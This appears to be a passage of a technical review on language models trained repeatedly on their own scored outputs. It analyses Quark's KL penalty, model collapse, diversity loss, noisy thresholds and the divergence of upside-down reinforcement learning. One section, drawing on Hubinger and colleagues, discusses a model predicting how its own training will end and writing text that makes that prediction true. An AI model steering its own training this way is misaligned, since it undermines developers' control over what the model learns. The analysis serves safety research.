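Because $\alpha = 1/20$, the reinforcement learning optimum in the last row is the distribution that the unpenalised loop reaches in round 20, where U's share is about $10^{-17}$. The anchored loop, with the same $\alpha$ as its penalty weight, still produces U in about one of every 21 samples.

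The cause is the order of the arguments in the divergence. Suppose $p_0$ gives a set of outputs total probability $a$ and the new model gives it $b$. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) contains an inequality which, applied to Quark's penalty, reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; a \ln \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \ln \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The right side grows without limit as $b$ goes to zero, so no gain in likelihood can make up for dropping the set entirely. Reinforcement learning normally penalises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$, which stays finite when $q$ drops an output. In the example, a model that writes only W has a divergence of 4.61 nats in this direction. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.23, while replacing U with W raises $\ln L$ by 2.20.

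The better direction for the KL penalty depends on whether the leftover outputs are worth keeping. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions in reinforcement learning on mathematics with a small Qwen3 model. Penalising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$ worked better, probably because the other direction kept the outputs more random than is useful for mathematics. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that output diversity declined continuously without a KL term. Adding one preserved diversity but lowered training accuracy, and the authors expect it to hinder learning if the original model is weak.

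### Pass-or-fail scorers and quantile labels

If the scorer always gives the same output the same label, some outputs have $L = 0$ and the convergence argument above doesn't apply, but we can solve this case directly. Let $s$ be the share of $p_0$ that the scorer accepts. After one round, the model stays at a fixed mixture of $p_0$ and the accepted part of $p_0$. The scorer accepts a share $(1 + \beta s)/(1 + \beta)$ of this mixture's outputs. With $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, it rejects 4.3% of them.

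With quantile labels, the penalty preserves a remnant of $p_0$ but barely slows the narrowing of everything else. Assume continuous scores and a fresh pool, and let $1/a_t$ again be the fraction of $p_0$ that makes up the top slice after round $t$. The penalised model mixes this slice with $p_0$, so the density of the next pool at the top is $(a_t + \beta)/(1 + \beta)$, and

$$a_{t+1} = K\, \frac{a_t + \beta}{1 + \beta}$$

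For $K = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the slice shrinks by a factor of about 4.8 per round instead of 5. After ten rounds it covers one part in 6.4 million of $p_0$, compared with one in 9.8 million without the penalty. The slice supplies 95.2% of the model's outputs, and the other 4.8% still come from the whole of $p_0$. A trainer who wants to limit how extreme the selected outputs become therefore has to stop early or loosen the labels.

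### Longer outputs

For longer outputs, Quark's penalty is no longer the same as adding whole samples from $p_0$, because the mixture applies at every token. The model in effect tosses a biased coin before each token and draws from $p_0$ with probability $\beta/(1+\beta)$. The chance that it never draws from $p_0$ in $n$ tokens is $(1+\beta)^{-n}$. For $\beta = 0.05$, this is 38% for 20 tokens and 0.8% for 100.

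Most of those draws are harmless because the original model's next token is usually acceptable. Suppose that $p_0$ picks an acceptable token 90% of the time, independently at each position, and that the scorer gives $c^+$ only to outputs with no bad tokens. The retrained model then picks an acceptable token with probability $(1 + 0.9\beta)/(1+\beta)$, or 99.5%.

| Length in tokens | Acceptable outputs from $p_0$ | Loop with a penalty at every token | Loop with 4.8% whole samples from $p_0$ |
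|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 91% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 62% | 95% |

The same $\beta$ lowers approval more on long outputs than on short ones, because with the token-level penalty every position is another chance to go wrong. Mixing in whole samples from the original model limits the loss to about 5% at any length, because a bad sample takes up only one place in the dataset.

The lower bound on an output's probability also weakens with length. Multiplying the token-level bounds shows that an output of $n$ tokens keeps at least $(\beta/(1+\beta))^n$ of its original probability, which is about $4 \times 10^{-27}$ for 20 tokens and $\beta = 0.05$. Even this bound holds only if every opening of the output occurs among the $c^+$ examples. If the model, conditioned on $c^+$, writes an opening that none of those examples contains, neither the data nor the penalty constrains what it writes next.

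### Theorems about mixing in reference data

Ferbach and colleagues study a version of their selection loop in which each new model trains on a mixture of reference data and people's picks. The reference data can be real data or samples from $p_0$. If $\beta/(1+\beta)$ again denotes the share of reference data, their Theorem 2.3 says that in every round

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^r] + \frac{\beta^2}{(1+\beta)^3}\, \frac{K-1}{K}\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

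when the loop starts from the reference distribution. Here $K$ is the number of candidates that the user chooses from. The theorem guarantees an improvement, but a tiny one if $\beta$ is small. In the three-output example with $e^r = L$, large $K$ and $\beta = 0.05$, it guarantees a gain of 0.00006, while approval actually rises by 0.70. Zhao and colleagues prove a stronger bound for large $K$, which eventually guarantees 0.028 here.

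Theorem 2.4 concerns the distance from the reference distribution. If $\beta > K - 1$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0) \;\le\; -\ln\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{\beta}\right)$$

The proof tracks the largest ratio between $p_t(y)$ and $p_0(y)$. Selection can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$ in one round, and a large enough share of reference data cancels this growth. Even with two candidates, the condition requires more than half of the training data to come from the reference, and Quark's $\beta = 0.05$ is far below that.

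Even a weak penalty bounds the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_t)$. In the single-token case, $p_t(y) \ge \beta p_0(y)/(1+\beta)$ in every round, so this divergence can't exceed $\ln\frac{1+\beta}{\beta}$, or 3.04 nats for $\beta = 0.05$. At the fixed point in the example, the divergence is 2.76 nats. Without a penalty, it grows without limit as U disappears.

Ferbach and colleagues did not prove that the mixed loop converges for finite $K$, but Zhao and colleagues did, under the same condition, $\beta > K - 1$. Each round then shrinks the distance to a unique fixed point by a factor of at least $(1+\beta)/K$. Whether the loop always converges with less reference data is an open question.

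When $\beta$ is small, reference data do little to protect the limit against scoring errors between nearly tied outputs. Suppose that in the earlier near-tie, where the true label likelihoods are 0.89 for V and 0.90 for W, the scorer rates V at 0.91. With $\beta = 0.05$, W's share still falls from 59% to 3%. With $\beta = 2$, its share would hardly change, but the model would mostly write U.

### Experiments with and without real data

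Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on classifier confidence with two parts real images to one part selected images, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. The ten classes now kept roughly equal shares instead of growing uneven, and the average reward rose before levelling off. This $\beta$ is forty times Quark's default weight, so the result doesn't show that 4.8% of reference data would be enough.

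In reviewing earlier work on models that train on their own outputs, Wei and Zhang likewise describe including enough real data in each round as a way to keep training stable. Real data can help more than samples from $p_0$ because they contain information that the original model lacks, while anchoring to $p_0$ preserves that model's mistakes as well as its strengths.

Without such an anchor, a loop can deteriorate badly in practice, even when a filter removes poor samples. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds, with no fresh human data. In each round they selected 5,000 programs, either without a filter, with fixed checks such as whether the code compiles, or with the model's own ratings. Every model ended below its starting score on both main benchmarks. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems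 with tests, Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate fell from 37.2% to 4.3% without a filter, 9.8% with the compilation check and 12.2% with the model's own ratings.

Under exact fit, the unfiltered loop would leave the model unchanged, so its decline must come from limited data and imperfect training. A penalty towards $p_0$ can limit how much these errors accumulate. Suppose that each round misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability. Without selection or a penalty, the total error can reach $t\delta$ after $t$ rounds. With the penalty, each round also shrinks the old error by a factor of $1 + \beta$, so the total never exceeds $\delta(1+\beta)/\beta$, or $21\delta$ for $\beta = 0.05$. Over five rounds, though, this penalty only reduces the worst case from $5\delta$ to $4.5\delta$. To prevent a decline as fast as Song and colleagues measured, a trainer would probably need a much stronger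 penalty.

Filtering for variety can slow the loss of diversity. *No Model Required* (2026) describes six rounds in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on its own text. Diversity fell in all three conditions tested, but it fell most slowly when text was selected by an estimate of its entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable the text is.

### What Quark's penalty changed in practice

Lu and colleagues varied $\beta$ in the toxicity task. Higher values lowered perplexity and slightly raised toxicity, as the mixture formula predicts. They also compared their exact penalty, which sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, against using no penalty and against using an approximation based on the log-ratio $\ln(p_0/p_\theta)$ at individual tokens.

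| KL term | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 3.1% | 13.29 | 0.83 |
| Approximate | 0.194 | 3.8% | 13.86 | 0.84 |
| Exact | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.72 | 0.83 |

The exact penalty lowered perplexity by 0.57 at almost no cost in toxicity, whereas the approximation made both slightly worse. Lu and colleagues suspect that the approximation is noisy. The algebra suggests a more basic problem, if their code evaluates the log-ratio at the token in the pool and differentiates it as part of the loss. The objective at that token is then

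$$\ln p_\theta - \beta \ln \frac{p_0}{p_\theta} = (1+\beta) \ln p_\theta - \beta \ln p_0$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the "penalty" would only scale up the ordinary likelihood by 5% and would not pull the model towards $p_0$. On this reading, the first two rows describe practically the same training method, and the gap of 0.57 in perplexity between them is mostly chance. The exact penalty's advantage over no penalty is no larger than that gap, so it may be chance too.

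*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) documents a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient, depending on how the trainer uses it. Settings with correct gradients produced models that performed better, both on tasks like those in training and on other tasks.

The near-equal toxicity scores may also reflect how Lu and colleagues sampled at test time. They used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. In the three-output example, W has 93.9% of the probability at the fixed point, so this method would produce only W. It would also produce only W at the reinforcement learning optimum. Much of what the penalty preserves lies among the unlikely tokens, so a test that discards them can hide both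 the penalty's good and bad effects.

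## How the prior and the meaning of the tokens drift

Even with a penalty toward $p_0$, repeated rounds change more than the approval rate. They shift the prior that each token reweights and change which outputs each token stands for. The model may also behave differently when its input contains no token, and finite pools lose outputs by chance. The exact-fit algebra describes the changes in the prior and in the tokens' meanings, but the other two effects require additional assumptions or measurements.

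### Counting the same approval again

With fixed labels and a fresh pool, the model's distribution under $c^+$ after $t$ rounds is proportional to $p_0(y) L(y)^t$. If $t$ graders judged $y$ independently and each approved with probability $L(y)$, they would all approve with probability $L(y)^t$. The model's distribution is therefore the same as $p_0$ conditioned on approval by all $t$ graders.

Whether this makes sense depends on why the scorer's labels vary. If the same person would judge the same text differently on different days, each new label adds information. But suppose U, V and W in the running example are types of output, each individual output is permanently good or bad, and 10% of U outputs, 60% of V outputs and 90% of W outputs are good. Then a second "good" label for the same output adds no information. The correct posterior stays at 59% U, 35% V and 6% W, whereas the formula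 gives 18%, 66% and 16% after two rounds.

An exact fit would prevent this error, because the model would learn to write only the good members of each type, and a second round would change nothing. A real network may learn only which types do well. If it still writes good and bad members of each type in their original proportions, each type will have the same approval rate in the next pool. The loop will then reweight the types a second time, as it would with a noisy scorer, even if the scorer is perfectly consistent.

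However often the loop counts an approval, under exact fit it moves probability only between levels of $L$, and outputs with equal $L$ keep their original ratio. If $P_t(\ell)$ is the total probability of outputs with $L(y) = \ell$, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_\ell P_t(\ell) \ln \frac{P_t(\ell)}{P_0(\ell)}$$

The change in the distribution of scores accounts for the whole divergence. This also holds for the loop that Ferbach and colleagues study, for any number of candidates $K$, because their multiplier depends on an output only through its reward. A trainer could use this to look for other kinds of drift. If the topics or style of equally rated outputs have changed since $p_0$, something other than selection by the scorer caused the change.

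Traits that the scorer ignores can still change if they are correlated with the score. If 30% of low-scoring outputs and 10% of high-scoring ones use the first person, first-person use falls from near 30% to near 10% as the loop shifts outputs from low scores to high ones.

### What the tokens come to mean

Under fixed labels, the scorer's standard stays the same, but what each token stands for changes with the pool of outputs. The meaning of the worse token, $c^-$, changes most. In the first pool of the running example, 847 of 1,000 samples get $c^-$, and 96% of those are U. After ten rounds with a fresh pool, about 141 get it, and 62% of those are W, which the scorer labels $c^-$ one time in ten. A trainer who then requested $c^-$ would mostly get W, the best output. In the limit, both tokens produce only W.

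If the labels are both fixed and deterministic, $c^-$ receives no examples after the first round. The network's shared weights keep changing, but nothing in the training data determines what the model would write under $c^-$.

Quantile labels ensure that every token has examples, but over the rounds all the tokens shift to outputs that rank higher among the original model's samples. The table shows this for a growing pool with $K = 5$, a single prompt, continuous scores and an exact fit. In round $t$, the first batch makes up $1/t$ of the pool. Only that batch contains the lowest-scoring outputs, so in the first four rounds the bottom fifth of the pool covers the worst $t/5$ of $p_0$.

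| Round | Part of $p_0$ labelled $r_1$ (worst) | Part of $p_0$ labelled $r_5$ (best) | Label of an output better than 85% of $p_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom 20% | Top 20% | $r_5$ |
| 2 | Bottom 40% | Top 6.7% | $r_3$ |
| 3 | Bottom 60% | Top 2.9% | $r_2$ |
| 4 | Bottom 80% | Top 1.4% | $r_2$ |
| 5 | Bottom 83% | Top 0.8% | $r_2$ |
| 16 | Bottom 98.6% | Top 0.02% | $r_1$ |

By round 16, a model that received the worst token would write outputs better than $p_0$'s median 84% of the time.

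A network that continues from its current weights has to unlearn each token's old meaning. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured a similar lag with facts instead of tokens. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on statements about where they lived. In one condition, 30% of the text was new and correct, the previous model wrote the rest, and each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations. Models that continued from the previous weights named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models that restarted from the pretrained weights.

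When nobody moved, however, the restarted models gave the right city for 19% of people, compared with 65% for the continuing models. For a quantile loop, this suggests that restarting from $p_0$ would reduce confusion about the tokens but discard useful learning, which the model would have to relearn from the next pool.

### The model without a token

Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the vectors for the low-quality tokens before releasing a model, so that nobody could use them to request toxic text. But users could still prompt the model without a token. Neither the exact-fit algebra nor Quark's penalty determines what the model would then write, because every training example carries a token and the penalty constrains only the new model's predictions with a token.

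Without a token in the prompt, the network may stay close to $p_0$ if it has learned to treat the tokens as switches. It may also write like the average of the pool, or apply the habits it learned under $c^+$ everywhere. Lu and colleagues always evaluated the token-trained model with the best token, and their ablation without a token left it out of training too, so their results can't distinguish between these outcomes. One could settle the question by giving the finished Quark model the usual test prompts without $r_5$ and comparing its toxicity with 0.527 for the original GPT-2 and 0.196 for Quark with the token.

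Le measured how shared weights drift in a loop without tokens. Le trained OPT-125m for ten generations on abstracts of research papers written after its pretraining, with 30% new human text in each generation, then tested how well the models predicted other human abstracts, compared with a model trained only on human text. For words outside the 1,000 most frequent, models that continued from their previous weights were worse by 0.83 nats per word, and the gap was still growing. Models that restarted from the pretrained weights were worse by 0.48, and the gap had levelled off. Quark also continues from its current weights, so it could lose general knowledge in this way even if its toxicity scores keep improving.

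### Losses from finite samples

Outputs can also disappear because a finite pool happens to miss them. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, describes this with a formula from population genetics. Let

$$H = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

be the chance that two independent draws from the model differ. Suppose there is no selection, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in $n$ retained samples exactly. Two draws from the new model pick the same retained sample with probability $1/n$, in which case they agree. Otherwise they pick two independent samples from the old model, which differ with probability $H$. The expected diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ per round:

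$$\mathbb{E}[H_t] = H_0 \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With $n = 20$, about 36% of the diversity remains after 20 rounds. With $n = 1{,}000$, 98% remains.

In this process, an item's expected share stays the same while random variation accumulates, which *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves for word frequencies. An item with share $p$ is missing from $n$ samples with probability $(1-p)^n$, and once it is missing, a model that only reproduces its samples can never recover it. If two equally good answers start at 50% each and $n = 20$, the standard deviation of each answer's share is 40 percentage points after 20 rounds. The exact-fit result that equal outputs keep their ratio then holds for the average share over many runs but fails badly in most individual runs.

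In the training loop, $n$ counts only the samples that carry the requested token. The formula overstates the loss of diversity for whole texts. Quark samples one continuation per prompt, so a learner that only tabulated a fresh pool would immediately lose all diversity for a prompt, but real networks also learn from similar prompts. The formula is more useful for features that recur across prompts, such as topics or phrases. The first top quantile in the toxicity run has 17,000 samples. At that size, 16 rounds of resampling would remove about 0.1% of a common feature's diversity, but a phrase that occurs in one text in 10,000 would have an 18% chance of missing the top quantile in the first round. If only 20 samples cover a topic, variations specific to that topic can disappear as quickly as in the example with $n = 20$.

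Trained networks can lose diversity more slowly or more quickly than the formula predicts. In Gilestro's experiments, networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly. An image generator favoured its most common outputs and lost diversity more quickly, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Excluding unlikely tokens when sampling a new pool would also speed up the loss.

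Adding samples from a source outside the loop, such as $p_0$, stops the decline in diversity. Without selection, if $m$ outside samples join a much larger number of inherited ones in each round, diversity settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the outside source's. One outside sample per round preserves two thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%. Preserving a particular rare output takes many more samples. An output that the source produces once in 10,000 samples has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 new ones.

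### Replacing old data or keeping it

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained on other models' output. Le studied it with a model that predicts each word from the previous two, retraining it twelve times on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, starting with text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When Le replaced the old text with newly generated text each time, the training text kept only 20% of its rare words, and perplexity on human text grew 7.7-fold. When Le kept all the earlier text, the training text kept all of its rare words, and perplexity grew only 1.3-fold. The rare words could not disappear in the second case because the original text never left the training set, so the perplexity result is better evidence that keeping earlier text helps. In the runs that replaced old text, the share of rare words kept was within 3 percentage points of what random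 sampling alone would produce.

Earlier work found the same benefit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that accumulating generated data alongside real data avoids collapse, but leaves human-filtered data to future work. In simulations for *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on data from a fixed number of recent models only delayed total collapse. When training used the real data and samples from all past models, one of 100 runs reached total collapse within 500 generations.

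Although Quark keeps adding to its pool, these experiments are less relevant to it than they might seem, because few old samples keep the best label. With $K = 5$, the first batch makes up a tenth of the pool in round 10, but by the growing-pool formula it supplies only about one in 2,000 of the $c^+$ examples. Accumulation keeps the pool varied, but this benefits the outputs under $c^+$ only if the network learns something general from samples with worse labels.

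In the ablation where Lu and colleagues trained on the best quantile alone, toxicity fell, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92 and the number of distinct word pairs relative to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspected overfitting, which is plausible given the size of the pool. If this run also took 500 gradient steps between explorations, it trained on each of the first top-quantile samples almost four times on average, compared with less than once when training uses all the quantiles. A model that only produced more of the most common outputs would write text with low perplexity, so the increase suggests that this model also picked up unusual wording that the scorer happened to rate highly.

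Le also tested a filter that kept the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability. Rare-word coverage fell to 5%, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half, so the lower coverage came from the choice of samples rather than their smaller number. Le did not test reward-based filters, but a scorer that favours conventional wording could have a similar effect.

### Is the trained model still a predictor?

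*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text. Given some text as evidence, the model infers what kind of situation would have produced it and predicts what comes next. Hubinger and colleagues argue that developers could choose evidence that makes safe text likely, such as the work of a careful human researcher. This would no longer work if further training turned the predictor into an agent that pursues reward.

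In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a reason to think that fine-tuning can preserve the predictor. With a KL penalty, the optimal distribution is proportional to $p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, which they interpret as a posterior, with $p_0$ as the prior and the exponential as evidence from the reward. Training then tries to find the closest available approximation to this posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal distribution gives probability only to the outputs with the highest reward. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictor conditioned in this way.

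Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not yet explain why, in an earlier experiment, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from $p_0$. The relation follows from one extra assumption, that rewards under $p_0$ are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimum then has a mean reward $\sigma^2/\alpha$ higher than that of $p_0$ and a divergence from $p_0$ of $\sigma^2/(2\alpha^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for every $\alpha$. This supports the Bayesian account only if the model stays close to these optima during training.

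One round of conditional training fits the Bayesian account more directly. If the fit is exact, the model's distribution under $c^+$ is $p_0$ conditioned on the scorer giving the best label. The model therefore predicts approved text from the original model, which can differ from approved human text. Suppose that 1% of $p_0$'s outputs are fluent nonsense that no person would write, and that the scorer always approves this nonsense but approves only 5% of the other outputs. After one round, nonsense makes up 17% of the model's outputs, whereas a perfect predictor of approved human text would never produce it.

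How well this account holds after many rounds depends on the type of label and on any penalty toward $p_0$. With quantile labels and an exact fit, the model is still $p_0$ given a single fact about the output, that it ranks above the current threshold. Later rounds raise the threshold without counting any evidence twice. With fixed, noisy labels, the model is $p_0$ given $t$ independent approvals, which overstates the evidence if the scorer would repeat the same mistake each time. With a penalty toward $p_0$ and single-token outputs, the fixed point blends the posteriors for zero, one, two and more approvals, because some outputs have passed through more rounds than others since they last came from $p_0$.

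In a weaker sense, the model remains a predictor throughout. Riis proves that a learner trained to predict the next token recovers the conditional distribution of its training text if it can represent that distribution. So in every round the model learns to predict its pool, but from the second round on, earlier versions of the model wrote some or all of the text under $c^+$.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model trained on its own outputs may come to predict text by AI systems instead of people. It might also predict how its own training will end and write accordingly, and that text would then become training data and help make the prediction true. The loop already has many self-reproducing pools, since any pool whose outputs have equal $L$ is a fixed point. But the exact-fit derivations give the model no way to anticipate later rounds, so a self-fulfilling prediction would require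 a network that had inferred its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues argue for this danger conceptually and do not demonstrate it experimentally.

They are also cautious about Decision Transformer. It usefully lets the trainer request a moderate reward, but the trainer can also request one far above anything in the data, where the model's behaviour is hard to predict. Quark's trainer can only request a quantile that the pool already contains. Repeated rounds can still lead to very high scores, but the scorer checks new samples at every step.

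Lu and colleagues measured how well one such model, a small GPT-2 trained against repetition, still predicts human text. Its perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text was 26.22 when given the best token, compared with 24.23 for a GPT-2 trained only by maximum likelihood. It predicted the next token correctly slightly more often (41.6% compared with 39.6%). The higher perplexity is compatible with the predictor interpretation, because a model that correctly predicts only unusually varied text should do worse on human text in general.

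## Noisy scores and tasks with several steps

A model that predicts approved outputs will also imitate those approved by luck. If the label records only success or failure, $L(y)$ is the output's expected success rate, so the fixed-label loop still converges to the outputs that succeed most often. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success would favour the same outputs. When the label instead records whether a noisy score passed a high threshold, the loop can converge to outputs that often pass but don't score well on average.

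### When a high threshold selects for luck

Suppose the model can write a risky output R or a steady output S. Each rating of R comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Ratings of S have a higher mean, 0.6, and a standard deviation of only 0.05.

| Threshold for $c^+$ | R passes | S passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.62 | 34% | 34% |
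| 0.70 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 0.003% |

A threshold of 0.8 is four standard deviations above S's mean score but only one above R's. One round at this threshold multiplies R's odds against S by about 5,000. If R made up 1% of the pool, it would make up 98% of what the retrained model writes under $c^+$. Reinforcement learning on the mean score favors S instead. With a KL penalty of weight $\alpha = 0.05$, its optimum multiplies S's odds against R by $e^{(0.6-0.5)/0.05}$, or about 7.4.

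A trainer with fixed labels can avoid this problem by keeping the threshold below 0.62. With quantile labels, the pool determines the threshold. At a threshold of 0.62, R and S both pass 34% of the time, so every mixture of them does too. The top fifth of any mixture therefore starts above 0.62, where R passes more often than S, so R gains in every round.

With a fresh pool each round, R's share rises from 50% to 74%, then 96%, then over 99.9%. The threshold climbs from 0.66 in the first round to 0.74 in the third and settles at 0.75, while the model's average score falls from 0.55 to 0.50. A rising threshold selects better outputs when scores are exact, but here it rises as the model gets worse, so a trainer could mistake it for progress. A growing pool slows the change without reversing it, because old and new batches together are still a mixture of R and S.

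Averaging several ratings of each sample helps, because $m$ independent ratings shrink both standard deviations by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. The two outputs still pass equally often at 0.62, but their shared pass rate falls. Once that rate is below $1/K$, the top bin starts below 0.62 and S gains instead. Stricter labels need more accurate scores. One rating per sample is enough for $K = 2$, but $K = 5$ takes five and $K = 10$ takes eleven.

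Even if the scorer is perfectly consistent, a network that learns only which types of text reach the top bin will come to favour a type like R, whose texts vary more in quality.

### Deterministic text and unpredictable environments

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model's state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so single-turn text generation is a deterministic environment apart from any noise in the scorer. The model's own sampling is also random, but training can change it.

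When an agent calls tools, browses websites or talks to users, the same action can get different responses. Suppose an agent can query either of two databases. One leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the original model queries them equally often. The scorer labels each finished episode correctly, so every $c^+$ example is a success. After one round, the agent chooses the better database 67% of the time under $c^+$, but it succeeds only 50% of the time, because retraining changes which database it queries but not how often each one leads to a correct answer. Each further round doubles the odds of choosing the better database. The environment's randomness has the same effect on the loop as a noisy scorer, even though the scorer makes no mistakes.

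Requesting a high return (the total reward of an episode) can produce a low one in such an environment. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which moderate returns are easy to get, high returns are rare whatever the agent does, and attempts at a high return can lead to dead ends. To add illustrative numbers, suppose a safe plan always earns 0.6, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Every stored episode with a return of 1 came from the gamble, so a model asked for 1 will gamble every time and earn 0.05 on average.

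The choice of stored episodes can make this worse. Srivastava and colleagues draw their requests from the best episodes in the buffer, which would lead the agent toward the gamble. The same rule can also help when the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and the trainer uses only records that run to the end of an episode. The buffer then gradually fills with successful attempts at a return of 1, and the loop becomes reward-weighted regression, which converges to the best policy.

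### A loop that never recovers

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample that generalises the earlier one with two outputs and two tokens. The agent receives one of two goals with equal probability and chooses once between two actions. Each action reaches its matching goal with probability $\kappa$ and the other goal otherwise.

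The best policy always takes the action that matches the goal and succeeds with probability $\kappa$. Whether the loop starts from this policy or from random choices, the agent takes the matching action with probability $\kappa$ after the first round and in every later round. Its success rate is then $\kappa^2 + (1-\kappa)^2$, which gives the earlier 52% when $\kappa = 0.6$. "Diverge" in the title means that the policies converge to something other than the optimum.

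Subtracting the two success rates gives the loss, $(1-\kappa)(2\kappa-1)$. It peaks at 12.5 percentage points when $\kappa = 0.75$ and is about one point at $\kappa = 0.99$. The loss is zero at $\kappa = 0.5$, where the outcome is pure chance.

The general result, their Lemma 4.1, is that the loop's policies cannot approach the optimum if, in some state with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. For each goal, the update reweights the same averaged policy by each action's chance of reaching that goal. If the worst action's chance is at least a fraction $r$ of the best one's, reweighting can change the odds between actions by at most a factor of $1/r$. For the reweighted policy to choose well for one goal, the averaged policy must therefore already favour that goal's best actions heavily, which leaves too little probability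 for the other goal's best actions.

Solving the inequalities in the proof for the error shows that, for at least one of the two goals, the agent takes a wrong action with probability at least $r/(1+r)$. In the counterexample with $\kappa = 0.6$, $r$ is 2/3, so the bound is 0.4, which equals the loop's error.

Štrupl and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with 10,000 episodes per round that performance fell sharply from the optimal start and did not recover. The lemma requires two competing goals, so it doesn't apply to a trainer who requests only $c^+$.

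### Convergence in nearly deterministic environments

These methods had produced useful results in practice, but the results still needed an explanation. The 2025 analysis treats upside-down reinforcement learning, goal-conditioned supervised learning and online decision transformers as versions of one loop. In goal-conditioned supervised learning, the agent must reach a given state within a fixed number of steps. Online decision transformers extend Decision Transformer with repeated data collection and a term that keeps the policy random.

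A command in this framework consists of an outcome $e$ and the number of steps $h$ in which to reach it. The trainer cuts recorded episodes into segments and labels the first action of each segment with the outcome and length that it turned out to have. Under exact fit, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s, h, e) \;\propto \sum_{h' \ge h,\; e'} P(e \mid s, a, h', e')\; \pi_t(a \mid s, h', e')\; P(h', e' \mid s, h)$$

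Here $(h', e')$ is the command that the agent was following. The first factor is the chance that $e$ then occurred after $h$ steps, and the last is the share of length-$h$ segments from state $s$ that came from this command. The sum causes the trouble because it averages behaviour under every other command into the new policy for $(h, e)$.

Online decision transformers use only segments that run to the end of an episode, so $h' = h$ and the sum is only over outcomes. If the trainer also discards every segment that missed its requested outcome, only one term of the sum remains and the update is reward-weighted regression. Discarding these segments removes the averaging but leaves far fewer examples, which slows learning.

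In a deterministic environment, the averaging does no harm. An action that once led to $e$ can do so again if the right actions follow, so relabelling never credits an action for a lucky outcome. Štrupl and colleagues prove that if the initial policy gives every action some probability, the policy is optimal from the first round on. It then succeeds every time on each achievable command, in every state it can reach while following such a command. Single-turn text generation is a deterministic environment, so the loop's one-round convergence with deterministic fixed labels is a case of the same principle.

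Their next result extends this to environments that are almost deterministic. For any fixed number of rounds and any tolerance, the loop's success rate is within that tolerance of the best possible if the transition probabilities are close enough to deterministic ones. The result doesn't specify how close they must be, and the required closeness may depend on the number of rounds. The length of the task also matters, because a command that is impossible in the deterministic environment can succeed by accident in the noisy one. In a task of $h$ steps, the probability of this is at most $h$ times the chance that a single step deviates from the deterministic transition. If that chance is 1%, the limit is 1% for a one-step task and 20% for a 20-step task.

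Nobody has shown that the policies converge in general as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Štrupl and colleagues study the policies that the loop keeps returning to, and prove that in two special cases these are near-optimal when the environment is close to a deterministic one. In the first case, episodes can start from every relevant combination of state and command. In the second, the deterministic environment has only one optimal policy on those combinations. The resulting error bounds do not depend on the initial policy.

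Their simulations of a random walk on three positions suggest that training for many rounds can hurt performance. Repeated rounds raised the success rate when the noise was small but lowered it when the noise was large. At one intermediate noise level, performance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. The best results generally came within the first three rounds.

### How a negligible event can change the outcome

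When an environment is not deterministic, a tiny change in its transition probabilities can have a large effect. Štrupl and colleagues show this with two families of environments that approach the same random environment from different directions. After two rounds of training, the success rate jumps where the two families meet.

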